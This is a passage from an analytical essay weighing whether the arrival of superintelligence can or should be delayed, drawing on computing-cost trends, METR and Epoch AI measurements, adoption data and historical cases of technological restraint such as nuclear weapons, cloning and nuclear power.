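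Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Miotti replies that slowing would do nothing to prevent extinction. Miotti would be right if the first superintelligence were equally dangerous whenever somebody built it. If research during the delay makes it safer, slowing helps, and the disagreement is about how much research is needed. Amodei hopes a year or two would achieve a lot, while Scher and colleagues want to be able to wait for decades.

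### Redirecting the effort

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 essay on threats to human survival. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies arrive, and therefore their order. He argued that they should try to develop defenses before the weapons. The principle doesn't automatically favor delaying AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should preferably arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people survive nanotechnology but not the other way round.

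Drago applies the principle to jobs. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users to control, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He thinks AI that assists workers should get the kind of early support that solar and wind power got. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind while they were uncompetitive, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and both now compete with fossil fuels. Drago says that renewables are close to half of electricity production, but that is nearer their share of generating capacity. They produce about a third of the world's electricity.

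One of his two levers is scarce talent. Few people can advance the most capable models, and money doesn't produce progress without them. When one researcher refused Meta's offer of a billion dollars, the company reportedly had to add another half billion. If enough such people chose to build assistive AI, the field would move in that direction. But the researcher eventually accepted Meta's money, so the example also shows how a rich company can overcome reluctance. Researchers are also losing this influence as AI does a growing share of AI research.

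The other lever is demand from people who want to stay employable, which Drago calls a "countermarket". A technology that harms people creates customers for a remedy, and workers facing replacement would pay for tools that help them compete for work. There are far more workers than employers, so he expects the makers of such tools to get feedback and improve faster. He adds that the chance is temporary, since people who have lost their wages can't buy much. Another difficulty is that employers decide whether to hire the workers who buy these tools, and a tool that makes one accountant better than another doesn't necessarily make either cheaper than a machine.

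The main test for both levers is the Mechanize founders' claim that full replacement wins on cost. Suppose a lawyer earns $60 an hour and checks 20 contracts an hour with an AI assistant, which comes to $3 a contract. An agent working alone costs $12 a contract today, but its price halves every year, so it matches her price in two years and then undercuts her. She can keep up only if her assistant also doubles her output every year. After five years she would be checking 640 contracts an hour, or one every five or six seconds, so the AI would be doing nearly all of the checking.

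In this example, assistance loses to replacement or gradually turns into it. The solar comparison fails here because learning can make nearly every part of a solar panel cheaper but does not make the lawyer's hour cheaper. Assistance would last longer in work where a person contributes something the machine can't, such as local knowledge or a relationship with the client. It would also last where the law requires a person.

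Drago gives a better answer with proposals that don't require people to beat machines at every task. He wants each person to have an AI trained on their knowledge and loyal only to them, and small firms to run cheap models on their own equipment. He also wants developers to build excellent narrow systems, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, instead of general replacements for workers. Loyal agents and local models could spread the income from machine intelligence more widely even if machines do most of the thinking. They would affect who controls the transition and benefits from it more than whether it happens.

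### "It will happen anyway"

Many people who build AI say they fear it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "deeply afraid" in a speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). They usually justify building it by saying that somebody else would otherwise. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him. Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-focused companies at the frontier.

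The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he accepted that the excuse is sometimes sound. But he thought people use it far too often, because they overlook side effects, such as the example they set, and treat a very small contribution to a harm as if it were none.

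Glover illustrated the second mistake with a hundred bandits who find a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one villager's bowl, each leaves one person hungry. If every bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit did, but they all still go without lunch. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the hunger. An engineer who brings superintelligence forward by an hour is like a bandit who takes one bean from every bowl, and still makes a difference.

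High pay also counts against the excuse that one's own choice changes nothing. A company has little reason to offer a researcher a billion dollars if the next candidate would do as well. The more accurate Drago's claim that talent is scarce, the weaker this excuse is for talented researchers. It is stronger for a junior engineer whom any of fifty equally good applicants could replace.

Anthropic says that its presence makes the outcome safer than its absence would. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they do, and he reports that competitors have copied Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company also encourages others to race when it races to superintelligence to set a good example.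 The objection is strong because it relies on the same influence that Amodei claims. If rivals respond to what Anthropic does about safety, they probably respond to its speed too. Whether the company does more good than harm depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

"It will happen anyway" is also a weaker excuse for a whole industry than for one company. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. An executive who says this admits that they could avoid the outcome by acting together, and so has a reason to work for an agreement even while continuing to build.

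### What a week is worth

The timing of superintelligence would matter even if its arrival were certain. Suppose each year of delay cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage point, because researchers use the time to make AI safer. With 8 billion people alive, each year of delay saves 8 million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). If the effect is spread evenly over the year, bringing superintelligence forward by one week means about 150,000 more deaths in expectation.

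Delay would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and Amodei and the Mechanize founders both expect AI to produce cures on a large scale. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, getting it a week earlier would save about 115,000 people. On these figures, haste would do slightly more harm than good. If AI would prevent a third of deaths, the week would save about 385,000 people, and haste would do far more good than harm.

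Amodei's own hopes for a slowdown support the opposite conclusion. If two extra years would reduce the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 8 percent, each year of delay would lower the risk by an average of one percentage point, and moving a week faster would cause about 1.5 million expected deaths. That is more than AI could prevent in a week even if it stopped every death in the world. But if a slowdown let a more reckless developer take the lead, it could increase the risk of extinction, and haste would then save lives both by reducing that risk and by bringing AI's benefits sooner.

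The result also depends on whose lives we count, and how. New medicines would mostly save old people, while extinction would kill children too. Counting years of life instead of deaths therefore makes delay look better, unless the medicines also stop aging. Counting future generations makes a much larger difference. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that if we give all possible future people equal weight, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

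These calculations also apply to small contributions. On the original figures, an engineer who brings superintelligence forward by one hour causes about 900 expected deaths and prevents about 700.

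## Is the growth of computing a law or a result of spending?

How soon the transition comes depends partly on how fast computing improves. Kurzweil believes computing improves by a law of nature, in which case people can do little to change when the transition comes. But if it improves because companies keep spending more on it, whoever supplies the money can hasten or delay the transition.

### Kurzweil's curve and today's chips

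For 2026, Kurzweil's curve gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000. To compare this with real chips, we have to decide what counts as a calculation, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip can usually multiply about twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying each chip's top speed by the length of the numbers in bits. On that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by the number of bits gives approximate speeds:

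| Precision | Operations per second per $1,000 | How many times higher Kurzweil's 2026 value is | Year his curve reached this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9 × 10¹³ | 1,300 | 2016 |
| 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 600 | 2017 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 300 | 2018 |

Even Google's TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data, falls short of the curve by a factor of about 240 at 8 bits. The shortfall is far larger for 32-bit numbers, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses to compare old and new hardware consistently. Nvidia's H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost about $26,000 in 2025. That is 2.6 × 10¹² operations per second for $1,000, and the curve is about 40,000 times higher.

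The 8-bit comparison is probably the fairest, since Kurzweil switches in 2000 to the less demanding calculations of neural networks. Applying his factor of 100 to the H100's 32-bit speed leaves a gap of about 400-fold, close to the 8-bit result. If his constant dollars are those of 2000, inflation nearly halves the gap. But Epoch AI's figures understate the gap, because they leave out the cost of the rest of the server and assume chips always run at top speed. For the same price, today's hardware is therefore a few hundred times slower than Kurzweil predicted.

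Computing is also falling further behind Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, so it doubles every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). On Kurzweil's curve it should now double in less than a year. If the 49% rate continues, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, his estimate for one brain, in about 2037 instead of 2023. It will buy 10²⁶ operations per second in the 2090s, whereas he expected this by the mid-2040s. These dates assume 8-bit numbers, and using 4-bit or 16-bit numbers would move them by 1.7 years.

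Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but without the steady rise in the growth rate that distinguishes Kurzweil's law from ordinary exponential growth. AI Impacts found that the cost of 32-bit computation had fallen tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century, but that by 2017 a tenfold fall was taking 10 to 16 years. For chips used in machine learning, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Since 2023 the gains have been uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then rapid growth as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

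### Kurzweil's other forecasts

Kurzweil was closer on supercomputers. In 2001 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene would reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005, and he predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's speed by 2010. A machine first reached 10¹⁵ in 2008, and supercomputers matched his brain estimate around 2012. He expected personal computers to match it by about 2020, but they are still far from it. He also predicted that computers would read and model written documents by the second decade of the century, and language models were beginning to do so at the end of that decade.

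The best-known scores for Kurzweil's predictions concern his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (they came true a year or two late), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives the 86% rate that his admirers often quote.

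Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, got a much lower score when he had volunteers grade the predictions. He split the predictions into separate statements, and the volunteers rated each on a five-step scale from true to false. Their ratings of the predictions for 2009 were divided roughly evenly between right and wrong. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 and judged more than half of them plainly false.

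Much of the difference comes from how generously the grader reads a prediction. The book said that people in 2009 would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing, and Kurzweil counted this as correct partly because people carried them in their pockets. The volunteers had no stake in the score, but they had no other forecaster to compare him with, so being right half the time about specific changes ten years ahead might be impressive, or many of the predictions may have been easy.

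Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seemed wild to most experts in 1999 and now seems reasonable to many. This is not strong support for his law of accelerating returns, because AI did not advance for the reason he gave. Computation has become cheaper much more slowly than he expected, so something else must have made up the difference.

### Moore's law as a shared target

Kurzweil mentions a rival explanation for the regularity of Moore's law. Randy Isaac, who was head of basic science at IBM, called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals." A chipmaker needs equipment, chemicals and design software from many suppliers, and it can't move to smaller transistors until all of them are ready. In the early 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. For up to fifteen years ahead, it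 listed how small the parts of a chip should be and which problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

A company making lenses for chip factories could then aim for a date when its customers would be ready. Each chipmaker also assumed that its rivals would keep to the schedule, and spent what it needed to keep up. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described trends like Moore's law as self-fulfilling prophecies, which hold because engineers and investors expect them to and plan accordingly.

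If the growth of computing follows a law, it should continue where nobody coordinates it, whereas growth that follows a target should change pace when the target changes. The early machines in Kurzweil's data support the idea of a law, because relays and vacuum tubes improved for decades before anyone had a roadmap. In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to introduce a new generation every two years instead of every three, which was faster than planned in the 1994 roadmap, so competition seems to have mattered more than the plan at that point.

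Intel said in 2015 that the time between its chip generations had lengthened to about two and a half years, and the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. Since the slowdown came first, the loss of a shared target cannot have caused it. More likely, shrinking transistors had become so difficult and expensive that few companies could still afford to do it, which made a common schedule less useful. A shared target can coordinate thousands of firms only while the next advance is physically possible and affordable.

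AI companies may now have a target of their own in METR's chart of the longest tasks that AI can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies fight to outdo one another's scores on it. They have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers in the hope of continuing its upward curve.

### The rising price of each doubling

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed to achieve this rose 18-fold, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper estimates the number of researchers by adding up what chipmakers and their suppliers spent on research and dividing the total by the wages of highly skilled workers. A trend that follows a law of accelerating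 returns should not need ever more effort to sustain it, because better tools should make each step easier.

There were about 21 doublings over those 43 years, so each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. By this estimate, if the industry had never hired more researchers, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but the second would have taken about 2.3 and the third about 2.6. By 2014 there would have been only about ten doublings, and the tenth would have taken between six and seven years. Chips would have held about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about three million times as many.

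The 18-fold figure may be too high, since some of the research went into saving power or creating new kinds of product. But correcting for this would not make the trend fit Kurzweil's model, in which 18 times the spending makes computing power grow 18 times as fast. The extra spending only kept the pace of growth from falling. Better tools did help, as he says, but the remaining problems became harder more quickly than the tools improved.

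Bloom and his co-authors do not show that chip progress would stop if budgets stopped growing. Ten doublings in 43 years is still about a thousandfold increase. If their pattern holds, money affects when computing reaches a given level, and a long period of flat spending could delay that by decades.

### Cheaper computation, more money and better algorithms

The computing power sold for AI has grown much faster than chips have improved, mainly because companies have bought many more chips. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold.

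Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The compute used to train leading language models has grown faster, rising fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has risen 3.5-fold a year. Computation that gets cheaper by 49% more compute per dollar each year accounts for most of the difference, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Over six years, cheaper chips alone would have multiplied training compute by about 11, whereas fivefold annual growth multiplies it by more than 15,000.

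This spending explains how AI could advance so far even though Kurzweil's curve failed. He predicted how much computing one person could buy for $1,000. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data center, cost billions of dollars and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. By Kurzweil's estimate for one brain, that equals about 150,000 brains.

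Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost rises 3.5-fold every year, a run five years later costs more than $500 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the biggest buyers of chips would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies can borrow to spend more, but only while lenders expect the investment to pay. If training budgets stopped growing, training compute would rise by about half each year instead of fivefold, unless companies trained for longer or diverted chips from other uses.

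Better algorithms, the third source, let a company get the same result with less computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score falls about fivefold to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this fall. Competition explains some of the rest, because it pushes sellers to cut their margins. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year.

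On these figures, better algorithms contribute about as much each year as larger budgets do, and both contribute far more than cheaper chips. But better algorithms also depend on money. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with more chips can test more ideas, and the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale. A shortage of money would probably slow algorithmic progress too, though nobody knows by how much.

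### What the growth has bought

Capability has grown at least as quickly as these inputs suggest. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration, two- to threefold, on three of the four measures it examined and none on the fourth. Several things changed at about the same time. One was that models used more computation to answer each question, which buyers pay for, so part of the acceleration came from their spending.

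METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, it reported that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, had found much the same pace and attributed it to companies rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share could not rise much further, but the slowdown hasn't come yet.

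METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, and that the human times come from people new to the project. A long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's job for that long. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

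AI companies' records of their own work also give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmarks gives task lengths more than thirty times greater. But OpenAI's completion rate has doubled from 23% in March, so performance on real work is also improving fast.

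The best evidence for accelerating returns now comes from research on AI itself. METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much the company's models speed up its own work. The models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and attributed most of it to AI, which is the feedback that Kurzweil described.

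The strength of the feedback is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say how much. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

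Machines may be starting to build their successors, but somebody has to keep paying for this kind of feedback. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, as much as many senior engineers earn in a year.

### Would capable machines do most of the world's thinking?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability does not determine how quickly AI changes society. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. A laboratory can improve its methods in months, but a hospital or a bank has to find out where a product fails, retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or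 the internet, which changed much of society over several decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for the adoption of AI is electricity. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

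Figures from 2026 fit this account. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from the year before, even though AI became far more capable over that year.

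Narayanan and Kapoor's critics reply that people don't wait for institutions before they adopt AI. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, pointed out that professionals were already using chatbots in their work. Judging by the figures for daily use, this informal adoption seems widespread but still light.

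A stronger reply is that an AI able to do a whole job would not require the reorganization that electric motors did. It could read the same documents and answer the same emails as the person it replaced. New companies could also start with AI workers and take customers from firms that were slow to change. This is plausible for software or advertising, but less so for medicine, where legislatures can keep requiring a human doctor's approval.

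The most serious problem for the argument is that AI research can advance with very little adoption of AI. A handful of companies could use AI to build far better AI even if most hospitals were ten years behind. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the same hospitals would still have to adopt the resulting machines. But this would slow the spread of a superintelligence only if it could not get around human institutions.

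Institutions also limit the results of thinking more than they limit who does it. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on patient trials. If machines did all the other work instantly, patients would still wait six years, but machines would have done nearly all the thinking. A hospital may require a doctor to sign every diagnosis, but if the doctor approves each one in a few seconds, the machine is making the diagnoses. Surveys that count AI users can't detect this change, because the doctor counts as one user both before and after it.

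In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania observes that people who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators, while their opponents extrapolate from METR's chart and the Epoch index. The two sides are measuring different stages, so both sets of figures can be accurate. A better test would be the share of work that organizations accept from machines without a person redoing or seriously checking it. If that share stays low for years after machines can do the work reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions set the pace.

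## Have societies given up technologies that would have paid?

People have declined to build many technologies, but examples that would quickly have made them far richer or stronger are much harder to find. Barnett and colleagues believe there are none. They argue that inventions arrive no matter who the inventors are, and that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide. If both claims hold, somebody will build machines able to do most of the world's thinking, even if hospitals and banks take decades to use them.

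### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor. For example, at least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed (quoted in Kelly 2010).

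Barnett and colleagues add examples of two people arriving at much the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of an almost identical design.

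The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, meaning that more than one scientist makes them independently, and that those made only once are exceptions that need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them without knowing of his work.

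A list of multiple discoveries leaves out everything that nobody discovered, so it can't show how often possible inventions are never made. Suppose 14,800 inventions are possible, and two teams each have an independent 10% chance of making any one of them. Both teams will make the same 148 or so, as many as Ogburn and Thomas listed. Only one team will make about 2,664 others, and neither will make the remaining 11,988.

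Brian Potter, who writes about the history of engineering, avoided part of this problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. He started from about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for rival inventors of each. He found independent efforts of some kind for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%).

Potter's list includes inventions made only once but omits those nobody made. We can estimate how many are missing the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, from how often they catch the same fish twice. If two equally able teams had attempted every invention, a 38% overlap would mean that each succeeded about 55% of the time and that together they missed about a fifth of the possible inventions. Many teams, each with a small chance of making any given invention, would together have missed about two fifths.

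Independent discovery is less common in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates from surveys and publication records that another team independently makes the same discovery for only 2–3% of typical scientific papers. If an abandoned idea has that chance each year of being published by someone else, it will more likely than not stay unpublished for 20 years. Important ideas, such as machine intelligence, attract more researchers. If their yearly chance is 10%, the probability of staying unpublished for 20 years falls to 12%.

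But this shows only that individual researchers are replaceable. A society that withdraws money and permission from a whole field removes the replacements too. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) warned that discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has identified well, because historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many tried and failed. He added that if funders supported fewer and fewer scientists working on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

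Inventors can also develop the same idea independently at about the same time, even when it has been possible for decades. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a history cited on (Roughly) Daily. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea independently in Moscow at about the same time, in the early 1950s. But scientists separated by rivalry don't always make the same discoveries. Clancy cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for 20 years until the Cold War ended and he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

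### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated societies converge on the same technologies. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they met people who had independently developed irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made separately. Drago replies that the Aztecs knew of the wheel from toys but never used it for transport.

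The Bowers Museum's *Wheeled Jaguar Effigy, Veracruz, Mexico* suggests that such figurines may have been ritual objects and attributes the lack of carts to rough terrain and a lack of draft animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Even so, wheels were less useful there than in Spain, so this is hardly a case of people refusing an obviously useful technology. Movable type was likewise less useful in China than in Europe, because Chinese printers, who had it four centuries before Gutenberg, needed thousands of different characters.

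The lost techniques Drago cites count more heavily against the idea that inventions soon follow once they are possible. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in about the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Knowledge of how to make Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Barnett and colleagues could reply that people eventually recovered both, but Drago objects that a claim with no time limit is unfalsifiable. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of technological determinism but makes a similar point about the founders' image of a stream running into a valley. Water can stay in mountain lakes and glaciers for a very long time, and the Amish still live without much of modern technology.

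Technologies that people deliberately refused are a better test than those they neglected or lost. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more study. Some of the technologies may have been bad investments.

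### Nuclear and biological weapons

Early attempts to hold back the atomic bomb failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but a French group published anyway. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a later analyst who drew the lesson that rivals won't consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

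Later efforts limited the number of states with the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this arrangement as one of the best precedents for governing AI. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only ten have ever built it and nine have it now. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked towards one and stopped. South Africa secretly built six and dismantled them around 1990. By 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia, although they had never fully controlled them.

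These states gave up a possible defense against stronger enemies. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to American pressure and relied on American protection instead, while South Africa felt less threatened as the Cold War ended. Ukraine may have given up the most, because Russia, which promised in 1994 to respect its borders, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Some members of the treaty, including Iraq and Libya, violated it by running secret weapons programs. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

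States went further with biological weapons and banned them. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and a treaty against developing or stockpiling such weapons took effect in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government acknowledged the program only in 1992, after defectors had described it.

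Germs are poor weapons for most purposes. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. Nixon also had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Soviet breach shows that a government may secretly pursue even a weapon of doubtful value if nobody can check, especially if it suspects its rival of doing the same.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have done it since, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. The expected payoff was small. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, a failure rate that few parents or doctors would accept. A clone of a brilliant engineer would take more than twenty years to grow up and might not choose to become an engineer.

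Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing several embryos and implanting a healthy one, so editing offers them little extra. The restraint may not last, since American startups began raising money in 2025 to research embryo editing.

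Biologists have had more success with narrow limits. In the mid-1970s, they paused some genetic engineering experiments until they could agree on safety rules. The American guidelines that followed prohibited only the most dangerous work, such as cloning the genes for toxins, as Scher and colleagues recount. Other genetic engineering work went ahead and grew into an industry.

### Nuclear power and supersonic airliners

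Nuclear power is a clearer example of societies giving up a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that held back from using it lost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, along with thousands of lives. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The United States never banned it, but safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*.

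Restricting the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new capacity by a constant fraction. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of plants and small experiments, so engineers learned less about building reactors cheaply and safely, and high costs became another reason not to build.

Countries that gave up nuclear power didn't need to cheat, because they could burn coal and gas or import electricity, as Italy does from France. Some countries have changed their minds as their needs changed. In 2025, Belgium repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power. Companies' needs have changed too, and Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, to help supply its data centers.

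Supersonic airliners are a much weaker example of restraint. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land because of their sonic booms. But Concorde, which Britain and France had paid to develop, could still cross the Atlantic, and did so until 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and only the two countries' national airlines bought it. The ban closed some promising routes, but there is little sign that airlines gave up large profits. In 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

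### Encryption

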